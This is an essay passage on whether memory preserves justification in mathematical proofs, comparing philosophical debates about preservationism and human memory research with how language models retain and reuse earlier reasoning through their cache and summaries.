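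A lemma from ten minutes ago has had little time to fade, so remembering it probably doesn't require help from background knowledge. Malmgren defends Burge here. She thinks memory clearly isn't always purely preservative, but that it is much less clear that it never is, especially in deductive reasoning.

The objection has more force for a lemma proved three weeks ago. The prover may remember that odd numbers have odd squares partly because the lemma fits with everything else she knows about odd and even numbers. If so, her justification for the lemma depends on much more than its original proof. But most of those other beliefs are mathematical, and if she has a priori justification for them, then by Christensen and Kornblith's own reasoning they don't make her justification for the lemma empirical.

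### Traces and pronouns

Matthen doubts that people preserve beliefs at all. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at Lumière, a restaurant in Vancouver. Suppose a friend tells him that someone else now has the job. Matthen then believes that Feenie *used to be* the chef. He hasn't forgotten anything, but this is a different belief. He concludes that he retained a memory trace, from which his mind can construct either belief depending on what else he knows.

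The same seems to be true of remembered scenes. Matthen quotes Freud's memory of playing in a meadow as a small child. In the memory, Freud saw himself from across the grass, a view he could never have had.

Matthen thinks that remembering involves an update even for sums, which never need revising. In his view, the update takes into account that a sentence of arithmetic always expresses the same proposition. Locke made a similar assumption when he relied on the principle that relations between unchanging things never change.

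If a prover needed this assumption as a premise, she would have to remember that premise too, which would restart the regress that Burge wanted to stop. If her mind only has to process sums differently from news about restaurants, that is a fact about how her memory works and adds nothing to her grounds for the lemma. Matthen allows that people sometimes can't control this processing. He also agrees with Burge that people can use what they remember without premises about how reliable their memory is, and suggests that his view may be only "a small correction" to Burge's.

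His objection applies to a lemma that the prover has stopped thinking about and must bring back to mind, but not to a very short proof, since he sets aside whatever a person can take in as one act. The prover must get the same lemma back, and a trace that reliably produces it would serve her as well as a stored belief.

Lawlor sides with Burge against Christensen and Kornblith, but thinks that defending him requires describing a mechanism that could preserve content. Her model is anaphora, the way a pronoun takes its meaning from an earlier phrase. In "Let p be the smallest such number; it must be even", a reader doesn't have to identify the number again, because "it" refers to whatever "p" referred to. Lawlor proposes that some thinking works like this as a basic feature of how the mind is organised, and rejects the idea that people have literal mental pronouns in an inner language.

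In the √2 proof, the prover's thought at line 6 would be about the lemma she proved because it refers back to her earlier thought, not because she retrieves a description and hopes it fits. That would explain how the content stays the same, but keeping a warrant takes more. "It" refers to the same number whether or not anyone had a good reason for the first sentence, so the prover still needs to have proved the lemma and to remain committed to it. The account is also most convincing for a single train of thought. Over three weeks, something has to maintain the link between the two thoughts, and if a person's background beliefs do this, Christensen and Kornblith can raise their objection again.

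### A prover who appeared at noon

Frise presents three dilemmas for preservationism. In the first, Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has since forgotten his evidence. At noon, a second man comes into existence with the same experiences, beliefs and dispositions as Smith, but all his apparent memories are misleading. Preservationism implies that Smith's belief is justified, but it implies nothing about the belief of his twin, who never formed it in the past.

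If the twin's belief isn't justified, two people with identical mental lives differ in justification. Many philosophers find this hard to accept because of a similar thought experiment, in which a woman deceived by a demon about everything around her still seems as reasonable as someone living a normal life. The twin hasn't been careless either, since he has no past.

Reliabilists may seem free to ignore such cases, because they think justification depends on more than a person's mental life. Frise answers that many of them have adjusted their theories to avoid this result. He adds that a benevolent demon may have given the twin his beliefs by a process that mostly produces true ones, which should trouble the remaining reliabilists. Another reply is that the twin has no stored beliefs, because a person can store only what he has consciously believed. Frise thinks this requirement would exclude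 too much, since memory alters information as it processes it, and people have never consciously considered many of the results.

If the twin's belief is justified, something other than preservation must justify it, and that might explain Smith's justification too. Frise mentions one candidate, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's proposal that a stored belief is justified if the person is disposed to recall it as something he knows. Smith and his twin both have this disposition. Frise doesn't endorse the proposal and claims only that it is simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* reports several objections to it, including one Frise makes elsewhere, that it is unclear when someone has such a disposition.

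This dilemma also affects short-term memory, because a twin could come into existence at any moment. Suppose a copy of a prover comes into existence at line 900 and seems to remember proving a lemma at line 40. Writing line 901 is as reasonable for her as it is for the original prover, even though only the original has carried out a demonstration.

Burge can say that memory can't preserve a warrant from a proof that never took place. That seems right if the question is who has demonstrated the theorem. Yet it seems reasonable for the copy to continue, and preservation can't explain why. A defender of Burge therefore needs a second kind of support for trusting what one seems to have shown, even if it is weaker than the support a proof gives.

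### Bad sources that people have forgotten

McGrath objects to a stronger form of preservationism, on which a belief formed irrationally also stays irrational unless the believer finds special reasons for it. Suppose your six-year-old son told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, which is false, and you believed him despite having good reason to doubt him. You have since forgotten where the belief came from. McGrath thinks it is now rational for you to keep it, because from your present point of view, dropping it would make as little sense as dropping most of the history you know.

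An opponent could say that you are blameless rather than justified in keeping your belief about Hannibal, like someone who has never learned why a common fallacy is a fallacy. McGrath replies that if you gave up that belief but kept your belief that there were three Punic Wars, you couldn't defend treating the two beliefs differently.

This is a good point about what to do with old beliefs, but it does little to weaken Burge's account of proof. The prover who dropped "x is not zero" from her lemma may, from her perspective, be rational to use the shortened version, but she doesn't prove anything by doing so.

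The example doesn't count against the weaker preservationism that Frise defines. His second dilemma concerns a belief that was justified when it was formed. Brown learned something from a textbook called *United States History*, and has forgotten the evidence and where she found it. At noon today she discovers that the book is mostly false. Does she lose her justification?

If she does lose her justification, she differs from a twin who is identical except for having learned the same fact from *American History*. The twin makes the same discovery about *United States History* but keeps her justification. Neither woman can see any connection between the discovery and her belief, so it is odd that the discovery should matter for only one of them. Frise adds that people remember the sources of few of their beliefs, so whenever they found out that a source was unreliable, they could lose their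 justification for many beliefs without noticing.

If Brown keeps her justification, there are other problems. A student who knows that the book is unreliable and forms the same belief from it today isn't justified, but Brown is, because she read it earlier. Frise calls this "grandfathering". Brown would also lose her justification if she remembered her source, so preservationism lets her benefit from forgetting, which preservationists usually criticise rival theories for allowing. Something could still defeat her justification, such as evidence that *whatever* she once relied on was inadequate, but people who have forgotten their sources rarely get such evidence.

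A preservationist can reasonably choose the first answer, because anyone who thinks that justification depends partly on the past should expect people to lose it sometimes without noticing. But the answer is hard to accept if this happens as often as Frise suggests.

Brown's problem mostly concerns long-term storage, but it can affect a long proof when the prover borrows results. If she took the lemma at line 40 from a handbook and later learns that the handbook is full of errors, she needs to know which lines to check. Writing the source in the margin solves this, however poor her memory is. A prover who proved every lemma herself is less exposed to the problem, although she could still learn that a method is unreliable after forgetting that she used it.

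### Failing to recall

In the third dilemma, Black has kept a justified belief. Someone asks him about it, and at noon he tries to recall the answer and can't. Nothing is on the tip of his tongue, and he doesn't even feel that he knows it. Does this failure reduce his justification?

Suppose Black's failure to recall the answer makes no difference to his justification, because everyone fails to recall familiar things now and then. Frise introduces two men who were just like Black until noon. One recalls the answer at once and vividly, and the other only dimly. People are more confident of what they recall easily, and ease of recall is a fairly good guide to accuracy, so the man with the dim memory seems less justified than the man with the vivid one. But on this supposition Black is as justified as the man with the vivid memory, so Black, who recalls nothing, is more justified than the man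 who dimly recalls the right answer.

A defender of the view could reply that vivid recall raises the other man's justification above Black's. Frise objects that someone whose belief fell just short of knowledge could then gain knowledge merely by recalling it. The defender could instead say that dim recall is a reason for doubt, but then a total failure to recall should also be a reason for doubt, which contradicts the original supposition.

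If failing to recall does reduce Black's justification, the best explanation Frise can find is that justification from memory requires a disposition to recall, which Black now has some reason to think he lacks. But Conee and Feldman explain justified stored beliefs with this disposition alone. Preservationists would be adding a requirement about the past to a theory that already works without it.

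A prover who can't recall her lemma can't use it, so inside a proof it hardly matters whether her stored belief is still justified. More realistically, at line 900 she may half remember the lemma from line 40 and be unsure whether it had a condition attached. If her warrant comes entirely from the original proof, this uncertainty doesn't weaken it, but it does give her a reason to doubt that she has the right lemma. Burge agrees that special reasons for doubt change what she needs, so he can explain why she should look the lemma up, whatever he says about Black.

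### Whether memory can create justification

Jennifer Lackey uses a series of examples to defend generativism, the view that memory can create justification. The easiest to accept involve a new belief. A man walks past a shop without wondering whether it is open. When someone asks him that evening, he recalls that the lights were on and people were going in, and only then comes to believe that it was open.

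It is harder to show that memory can create justification for a belief the person already has. In *Preserving Preservationism*, Senor (2007) denies that Lackey's cases show this but believes that other cases do. He thinks a carefully stated preservationism is consistent with those other cases because it concerns only beliefs that were already justified.

When a reason for doubt goes away, memory can seem to have created justification. Suppose a colleague tells a prover on Monday that her lemma has a gap, and she stubbornly goes on believing the lemma. On Friday the colleague admits he had misread her proof, and now her belief is justified again, though all she did was keep it. Memory need not have created that justification, because the proof supported the lemma all along and the colleague's report undermined that support only until he withdrew it.

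But her justification may not be the same as it was at the start. Malmgren describes someone who hears a theorem from one professor and is then told by another that the first is unreliable. Later, this person catches the second professor spreading lies about the first. Malmgren says that the person knows the theorem again, but not a priori, because the knowledge depends on what the person found out about the second professor. By the same reasoning, the prover may now know her lemma partly because of a conversation on Friday. This can happen as easily within a single long proof as over years.

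Reconstructed memories are a more serious challenge because they may contain something the person never believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prevailing view is that remembering normally generates content, most clearly when people remember events, but there is little evidence that this makes memory less accurate in general. Frise cites Kourken Michaelian's argument that memory can justify people in believing content that never entered it. He grants preservationists that memory typically stores beliefs, but warns that if it did not, their view would apply to very few beliefs and explain little.

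This can happen to a lemma within one proof. In the √2 proof, the prover shows that odd numbers have odd squares. At line 6, the lemma may come to mind as the claim that a whole number with an even square is even. The two are equivalent, but she may never have believed the second before, so strictly speaking she has no earlier belief in it to preserve.

Someone who denies that memory creates justification can say that the first prover made a quick inference from the lemma she retained. This is plausible in her case because the inference is valid. But the other prover's version without "x is not zero" does not follow from her original lemma. A generativist might still count the other prover as justified if her memory is generally reliable and she has no reason for doubt. A demonstration also requires the remembered version to follow from what she proved.

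## What people and language models keep from one step to the next

Psychologists can help answer whether a prover later remembers the lemma she proved or a slightly different one. Their best-known experiments tested how people remember stories, word lists and events, so any conclusion about lemmas involves some extrapolation.

### Rebuilt stories and missing words

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported the classic experiments on memory for stories in *Remembering* (1932). Twenty people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story of a little over 300 words, twice at their normal speed. They wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, and again after days, months or sometimes years. Their versions were shorter and more conventional than the original. Canoes became boats, hunting seals became fishing, and many people dropped the ghosts or explained them away.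 Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from a general impression and a few striking details.

Bartlett tested people whenever he happened to meet them again, and he gave few statistics. In 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson found that people made far fewer changes in recall when told to be strictly accurate. People writing proofs presumably try to be accurate, so Bartlett's results may exaggerate how much they would change what they remember.

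Word lists allow more exact measurement. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, adapted a method that James Deese had used in 1959. Their subjects studied lists of 12 words that were all associated with a word not on the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". People produced the missing word 40% of the time when they recalled the list immediately afterwards. This rose to 55% in a second experiment with more lists, and on a later recognition test people accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had studied.

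How often people falsely remember a related word that wasn't on a list depends heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce this error. With some lists, 60% or more of the subjects made it, and with others far fewer did. Miller and Wolford (1999) suggested that people may just be more willing to say a word was on the list when many of its associates were. This could explain some of the recognition results, but it explains less naturally why people come up with the missing word unprompted.

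A prover could make a similar mistake with lemmas. Suppose she has shown that if p² is divisible by 2, then so is p, and has shown the same for 3, 5, 6 and 7. Weeks later she may "remember" showing it for 4 as well, which, like "sleep", fits in with the rest. But the lemma is false for 4, and it is the false step in the student's proof that √4 is irrational.

However, the word-list experiments test whether people remember what happened on a particular occasion. Salvaggio reports in *The Justification of Reconstructive and Reproductive Memory Beliefs* that psychologists mostly regard memory for experienced events as reconstructive but memory for facts as reproductive, meaning that people get back roughly what they stored. In one of Salvaggio's examples, people who had spent time in an office later remembered seeing books there, although there were none, presumably because they filled in the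 scene from their knowledge of offices.

If this division is right, the experiments are more of a problem for Locke than for Burge, because Locke's substitute proof starts from the memory of an event ("I once clearly perceived a proof of this"), while Burge's prover uses the lemma itself, which is a fact. But the two kinds of memory aren't fully separate, and Christensen and Kornblith argue that background beliefs also affect which facts people retain.

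### Wording, meaning and the size of a thought

People usually remember a sentence's meaning longer than its wording. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, people listened to short passages and then judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When tested immediately, they noticed changes in both wording and meaning. After another 80 syllables of the passage, about half a minute of speech, they still noticed most changes in meaning but were close to guessing about changes in wording. Psychologists call memory for wording verbatim memory and memory for meaning gist memory. Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna proposed that people store both at the same time and that verbatim memory fades sooner.

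Remembering the gist is enough for most conversations, but in mathematics a small change of wording can make a true statement false. "For every number there is a larger one" and "there is a number larger than every number" could both leave the impression that numbers go on forever, but only the first is true. A prover who dropped the condition "x is not zero" from her lemma still kept the gist as a beginner would understand it. An expert knows that the proof divides by x, so she understands the condition as part of the meaning and can restore it even if she has forgotten the words.

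People can also keep very little in mind at once. In 1956 George Miller estimated the limit at about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that it is nearer four when people can't rehearse or group them. But a single item can be a group of several things. In the early 1970s, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for five seconds. A master could then replace about 16 pieces from memory and a beginner about 4, but the master's advantage nearly disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The master saw familiar groups where the beginner saw separate pieces, much as a practised reader sees "p² = 2q²" as one equation rather than six symbols.

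Learning Subwiki's *Memorization in mathematics* quotes a 2018 blog post in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this limit a hugely important part of why mathematicians find some statements interesting and not others.

### Regenerating a proof from a few ideas

Gowers developed this thought in a 2007 chapter on memory and mental arithmetic. Hanna (2014) reports in *The Width of a Proof* that he observed that some proofs take a lot of direct memorising while others "generate themselves". Someone who knows a proof of the second kind remembers an idea or two and works out the rest when needed.

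Gowers borrowed the term "width" from computer science, where it refers to the storage an algorithm needs. The length of a proof is the number of its steps, and its width is roughly how many separate things a person has to hold in mind at once to follow or produce it. His example from mental arithmetic is 47 × 52. By the usual method, a person works out 47 × 2 = 94, remembers it while working out 47 × 50 = 2,350, and then adds the two. Another method is to notice that 47 × 53 is (50 − 3)(50 + 3), which is 2,500 − 9 = 2,491, and then subtract 47 to get 2,444. The second method leaves fewer digits to remember because it uses an idea, the difference of two squares, in their place.

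Gowers also discusses a proof that √2 is irrational which makes no use of odd and even numbers. It depends on one equation:

√2 = (2 − √2) / (√2 − 1)

Suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms, with p and q positive. Substituting p/q for √2 on the right side of √2 = (2 − √2)/(√2 − 1) and multiplying top and bottom by q gives p/q = (2q − p)/(p − q). Since √2 lies between 1 and 2, p lies between q and 2q, so 0 < 2q − p < p and 0 < p − q < q. The new fraction equals p/q but has smaller terms, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

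A prover has to remember the equation √2 = (2 − √2)/(√2 − 1), because nobody would think of it by just following the logic, but everything after it is routine. She doesn't have to remember it accurately. If she writes √2 + 1 in the denominator by mistake, multiplying out gives √2(√2 + 1) = 2 + √2, not the 2 − √2 she needs. Trying to use a misremembered idea tends to expose the mistake, which may not happen with a misremembered finished lemma.

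Hanna questions width as a measure because it isn't clear how to weigh a concept such as the difference of two squares against a few digits, or whether an idea someone has known for years should count the same as a number needed for ten seconds. Hanna also thinks Gowers may link remembering a proof too closely to understanding it, since someone can learn the strange equation by heart without knowing why anyone would write it down.

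Gowers's account changes what reconstruction means for a prover. A mathematician who rebuilds a proof can check every step as she goes, whereas Bartlett's readers could not check a rebuilt story without the original text. If her steps are right, they need not be the ones she used last year. In Burge's terms, which Gowers doesn't use, she gets a new warrant for the theorem instead of preserving the old one. Rebuilding shortens the time over which she has to rely on memory, but she still needs it to preserve steps while she works.

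### How a language model reads its earlier text

The text of line 1 of a language model's proof is still in its context, so the model doesn't have to rebuild that line. The model uses the text through attention, which reads the key-value cache.

Suppose the model is partway through line 7. At each layer of the network, it turns the numbers that represent the newest token into three lists, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query determines which earlier tokens are relevant now, the key determines which queries a token will match, and the value is the information that the token contributes when there is a match. The key and value go into the cache. The network then computes

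softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

Here q is the query, K is a table with one row for each key so far, V is the same kind of table for the values, and d is how many numbers each key contains. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, sets out the calculation in full:

1. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, and add up the products. This gives one score per token (qKᵀ).
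2. Divide every score by √d, because longer lists tend to produce larger scores.
3. Raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total. This step is the softmax, and it turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add the results.

In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, d is 64, so √d is 8. Suppose there are only three tokens: "common" from line 1, "even" from line 3 and a "so". If their scores are 24, 16 and 0, dividing by 8 gives 3, 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, and the three values are blended in those proportions. GPT-2 small makes 12 such calculations in each of its 12 layers, or 144 for every token it processes. In real models, these calculations are rarely as easy to interpret as this example.

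The stored entries never change as the text grows. When the network processes a token, it gives every later token a score of minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The entries for line 1 therefore can't depend on anything after line 1. This is true at the first layer, and also at every layer above it, because each layer uses only the results of the layer below. Pakniyat proves that reading from the cache gives mathematically the same result as processing the complete text again, so another server that rebuilds the cache from that text should get the same entries.

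People can update a belief when they learn something new, as Matthen did when he heard that his favourite chef had left the restaurant. But if a language model writes at line 50 that line 40 was wrong, the entries for line 40 do not change. Later passes have to pick up both the mistake and the correction, and give more weight to the correction.

A person can reread the first line of her proof at the end and notice something new in it. A model can't reread line 1 in this way, because it computed the entries for "no common factor" before it had written anything that needed those words, and those entries don't change. The closest it can come is to write the line out again, which creates new entries that take the intervening text into account.

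Some models also keep less than this description suggests. When a text is too long for the context, a simple system drops the oldest tokens, as in Pakniyat's model. In the √2 proof, that would remove the assumption before anything derived from it. Other models limit how far back most of their layers can read. In Olmo 3 7B, which Kontonis and colleagues used in some of their experiments, 24 of the 32 layers can read only the last 4,096 tokens, while the other 8 can read the whole context.

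### A stored line that the model fails to use

Attention gives weight to whatever best matches the current query, so a line can be intact in the context and contribute almost nothing. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that the models of that time answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long context, and worse when it was in the middle. People show a similar pattern when they recall lists of words. Developers have since greatly improved how models handle long contexts, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

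Marjanović and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, by hiding an invented fact about the user, such as what he thinks snooze buttons are for, in 120,000 tokens of unrelated text. The model found the fact in 95 of 100 cases. In some of the other five, it produced incoherent text, including a passage in Chinese about programming.

The second test is closer to a long proof, because the model had to recall something it had written itself. The researchers asked it to choose a historical fact, solve ten problems from the AIME (a difficult American school competition), and then restate the fact. In 30% of the 50 runs, the model didn't state a fact at the start. In the other 35 or so, it restated its fact correctly nearly 85% of the time. The failures included leaving out the fact and breaking down into gibberish.

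With so few runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 94%, and newer models may do much better. A random historical fact also differs from a lemma, because solving the ten problems doesn't require it. But the test does show that a model can fail to retrieve a fact that is still in its own earlier text, whereas a person who fails to recall her lemma may have lost it.

*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) reports a more surprising gap. The models read lines such as "Box F has the needle", followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, and then had to say what one of the boxes contained. The swap instruction names no objects, but the model processes it after reading what is in the boxes, so the cached entries for the instruction might still contain that information.

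Wu and Shomali blocked access to the lines about the contents and left only the swap instruction readable. Three small models then named the right object at most 6% of the time. The researchers next trained a small add-on that changed how a model reads its cache but not what it writes there. With the add-on, the models named the right object in 75% to 100% of cases. The information was therefore already in the cache, but the unmodified models could rarely use it.

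In another task, the unmodified models did use those entries, but more to find the line they needed than to record the result. A model read a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, followed by the instruction a = b + 1, which should change a to 19. The researchers replaced the cached entries for the instruction with entries from a text that had a = c + 1. The model then answered 21, which is c + 1, in 64% of cases, compared with under 1% before the replacement.

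These were small models doing artificial tasks, and in ordinary use nobody hides the lines that the reference points to. People also often remember where something is written without remembering what it says. A prover may recall that the lemma she needs is halfway down the third page of her notes but be unable to state it.

### Models that replace their reasoning with summaries

Long contexts take up a lot of computer memory, so researchers have trained models to discard most of their reasoning as they work. In Memento, a method developed by Kontonis and colleagues, the model writes a block of reasoning and then a short summary of it. After that, it can read the summary but not the block. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries about 194.

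One example asks for the sum of the tenth terms of all whole-number arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. The difference d between terms has to divide both 20 and 30. The model's first summary records this condition and lists the possible differences as 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model needs nothing else from the first block to calculate the tenth terms, which are 13, 22, 49 and 94 and add up to 178.

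Kontonis and colleagues had other language models write the example summaries for training, but only 28% of the first drafts met their standard. The drafts usually kept the gist but left out exact formulas and intermediate values, just as people remember the gist and lose verbatim details. One draft mentioned that the reasoning had proposed a method for calculating basketball playoff odds, but omitted the formula the method needs. After a round of criticism and rewriting, 92% passed.

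The trained models lost some accuracy, but larger models lost less. On the 2026 AIME, a model with 32 billion weights fell from 75.2% to 72.6%. Its accuracy fell nearly half as much when the researchers trained it on the same reasoning without summaries. A model with 8 billion weights fell from 66.8% to 57.3%, then recovered to 64.9% after further reinforcement learning.

These models keep more than the words of each summary. The model writes a summary while it still has access to the original block, so the block affects the summary's cached entries, which remain after the block is removed. Kontonis and colleagues tested whether this matters by deleting those entries and computing new ones from the same words, with the block hidden. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

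The researchers also put a random five-digit number into a block and trained a separate program to read it off the cached entries for the block's summary. The summary had nothing to do with the number, yet the program got 65% to 71% of the digits right, where guessing would give 10%. The program got about a quarter of them right from the next summary, which the model wrote after it had lost access to the block. It did no better than guessing from a summary written before the block, which could not have held any information about the number.

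The model may not use all of this information, since Wu and Shomali's experiment shows that a trained program can extract information the model doesn't use. The 15-point drop is better evidence because it concerns the model's own answers, but part of it may have another cause. The model had learned to work with entries computed while the block was present, so the recomputed entries may have been unfamiliar to it as well as less informative.

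The comparison resembles Locke's case of Newton and the visitor, who read the same sentence in the same book. The model has the words of the summary in either case, but only the original entries also keep something from the work behind them. No one has shown that this is a memory of having proved anything, but it does make the model better at continuing.

Other methods carry forward only text. In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, deletes the reasoning, and starts again from the problem and the summary. A model with 4 billion weights solved 40% of the problems from a recent mathematics competition in a single attempt of up to 16,000 tokens. With 12 rounds of reasoning and summarising, it solved 57%, which rose to 66% after training to work this way.

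The untrained model did worse when Wu and colleagues gave it its full previous attempt instead of a summary, solving only 47% to 50% of the problems. They suggest that the full text contains distracting material and makes the context longer than the model is used to. But accuracy also fell when the summaries were very short, and was highest when they had at least two paragraphs. The choice of what to drop matters for these models, as it does for a mathematician using lemmas.

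*Directional Attractors in LLM Reasoning* (Barakat, Limgenco and Tekin, 2026), a small study, tested a way to restore what summaries lose. A model saved useful tricks from earlier problems and retrieved the ones most similar to the current question. With the best setting, accuracy on a set of school competition problems rose from 77.3% to 80.3%. On a mixed set of science questions, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 34.6% when the model retrieved many tricks. The study ran each question only once per setting, so these differences could be partly chance. Still, similarity is an unreliable guide to relevance, as in the word-list example, where "sleep" was very similar to the listed words but was not on the list.

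### Rebuilt human memory and verbatim machine memory

An ordinary chain-of-thought keeps an exact copy of earlier steps as long as it fits in the context, whereas human memory reconstructs them. If the model wrote "x is not zero" at line 40, those words are still there at line 900. A human prover can lose the condition without noticing.

A language model often restates its earlier results, and in restating a lemma it can drop a condition. Its context then contains two versions of the lemma, and a later step may use the wrong one. A human prover can make the same error, but the model's correct version is still in the text and can be checked. Later steps may not actually rely on either version.

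The contrast also exaggerates how inexact human memory is. Most people know their own phone number, and many know a² + b² = c², symbol for symbol. If Salvaggio is right that people mostly reproduce facts and reconstruct events, a mathematician may remember a lemma quite accurately but be wrong about when and how she proved it.

When a model works from summaries, the contrast with human memory mostly disappears. A summary may leave out a condition, just as a person's memory may, and the model can no longer read the original text. With Memento, the cache also keeps some trace of the original block, but nobody can read it without special tools, and nobody has shown that it preserves conditions like "x is not zero".

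Salvaggio proposes that rebuilding a memory is a kind of inference, so the result is justified if the materials are justified and the inference is good. A lemma that a prover has rebuilt would then need support from the rebuilding as well as from the original proof. The proposal concerns only people, but it suits language models too. If it applies to them, whether a summary is justified depends on how well the model summarised as well as on the reasoning that the summary replaces.

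Gowers's mathematician avoids the difficulty by working the result out again. Wu and colleagues found that their models most often did something similar. One problem asked for distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. The summary contained a proposed answer of 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, which add up to 855. In the next round, the model began by checking this answer digit by digit and referred to whoever had proposed it as "they".

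## Whether later steps treat earlier ones as proved and depend on them

On Burge's account, a prover's memory keeps a lemma as something she has judged to be true, and the lemma supports her theorem only if she reasons from it. A language model can have the line "p is even" in its context without having judged it to be true and without reasoning from it.

### Having a proof and believing because of it

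The basing relation holds between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye imagines two students, Anna and Barry, whose excellent marks give them both strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will because of her marks, but Barry believes he will because he hopes so. Barry's marks are a good reason for his belief, but his belief isn't based on them.

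A person can likewise remember a proof without basing her belief on it. Suppose a student knows all seven lines of the √2 proof by heart and can explain each one, but believes that √2 is irrational only because her calculator shows 1.41421356 with no repeating pattern. This is a bad reason, since the decimals of 1/17 repeat only after sixteen digits, more than most calculators show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out several theories of what was missing. On causal theories, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes or sustains it in the right way, but the "right way" is hard to define. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees her helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing that his leg hurts. On the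 dispositional account, as Bondy (2017) describes it in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if the person would revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. By this test the student's belief does not rest on her proof, because she would still trust her calculator if someone found a gap in line 3.

Keith Lehrer thought that causes matter less than this. He described a superstitious lawyer who finds a complicated but sound argument that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer sees that the argument is sound, but he believes its conclusion only because of his faith in fortune-telling cards. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, and the example of the student with the calculator suggests that Goldman was right. Marshall Swain proposed a compromise in which a belief can also be based on a reason that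 would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent.

The theories also disagree about how far back in a long proof the basis for believing the theorem extends. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, so on his view the belief is based on the last few lines, and it depends on a lemma from line 40 without being based on it. Keith Korcz holds that nobody can base a belief on a reason she no longer has. A preservationist who holds that a forgotten proof still justifies belief in a lemma must therefore either reject Korcz's condition or say that justification can outlast the basing relation that produced it.

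Some philosophers think inference requires more than a causal link between premises and conclusion. Under Paul Boghossian's Taking Condition, a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support it and draws the conclusion because of that. Smithies quotes this condition and argues against it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that on such demanding accounts, a system without beliefs can't reason. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether their outputs are stable enough for them to count as pursuing goals. Researchers can still test whether later text causally depends on earlier text without settling these questions.

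### A line that the model takes back

Suppose a model reaches line 5 of the √2 proof and writes "Then q² = 4k²", forgetting to halve. It continues with "Wait, 4k² = 2q², so q² = 2k²", and then writes line 6, "So q is even". The context now contains both equations. Because cache entries never change, only the words after the wrong equation show that it was corrected.

Line 6 follows from either equation. If the model derived it from the withdrawn one, line 6 would be true and look fine, but it would depend on a mistake.

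A person who corrects herself may also remember her wrong equation for weeks. Korcz's theory allows for this, because a reason that someone keeps but rejects no longer supports her belief. In his example, a man concludes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because Neruda was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. He later notices that the inference is invalid and relies on Neruda's Nobel Prize instead. He still believes that all great poets are revolutionaries, but that is no longer his reason for thinking Neruda was a great poet.

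It is less clear that a model keeps a commitment to the corrected equation. No entry in the cache is marked "established", so each later forward pass has to work out which equation to use from the surrounding tokens, such as the "wait" between the two. The model may therefore keep the text but decide again each time which equation to trust, as someone reading a stranger's notebook would.

However, the model processes the correction once, and later passes read the stored results, so they needn't assess the two equations from scratch. It isn't clear that people label their lemmas either. Being committed to a lemma may be little more than being disposed to keep using it, and a model that reliably continues from q² = 2k² has this disposition. Burge doesn't ask his prover to reconsider her lemma each time she uses it. This defence depends on how reliably models stop using withdrawn lines.

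*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports a test of whether a withdrawn statement still affects a model's predictions. The researchers used 200 short texts, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday.", and measured how probable each day was after "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the comparison texts, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead. In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement raised the odds of Thursday against Monday by a factor of about 1.8 to 10, relative to the comparison texts. The correction had not fully cancelled the statement in those models, though this doesn't mean that they usually answered "Thursday".

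In six models, the effect survived when the researchers blocked only the answer from attending to the withdrawn sentence, but disappeared when they blocked all later tokens from attending to it. The old value therefore reached the answer through the text after the withdrawn sentence, including the correction itself. This supports the idea that later tokens store the results of processing earlier ones, and here those results included some of the rejected value's influence.

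Models have more trouble when a text changes the same item repeatedly. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested this and found that wrong answers were mostly values that later updates had replaced. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in people proactive interference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, old material disrupted new material more than the reverse, whereas people learning word pairs usually show the opposite pattern.

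These results fall short of showing preserved commitment. They also concern arbitrary facts, such as the day of a meeting, which a model can't work out by reasoning. In a proof, a model that is unsure which equation is correct can divide both sides of 4k² = 2q² by 2 again. That would be fresh judgment, and a careful person would do the same.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the text

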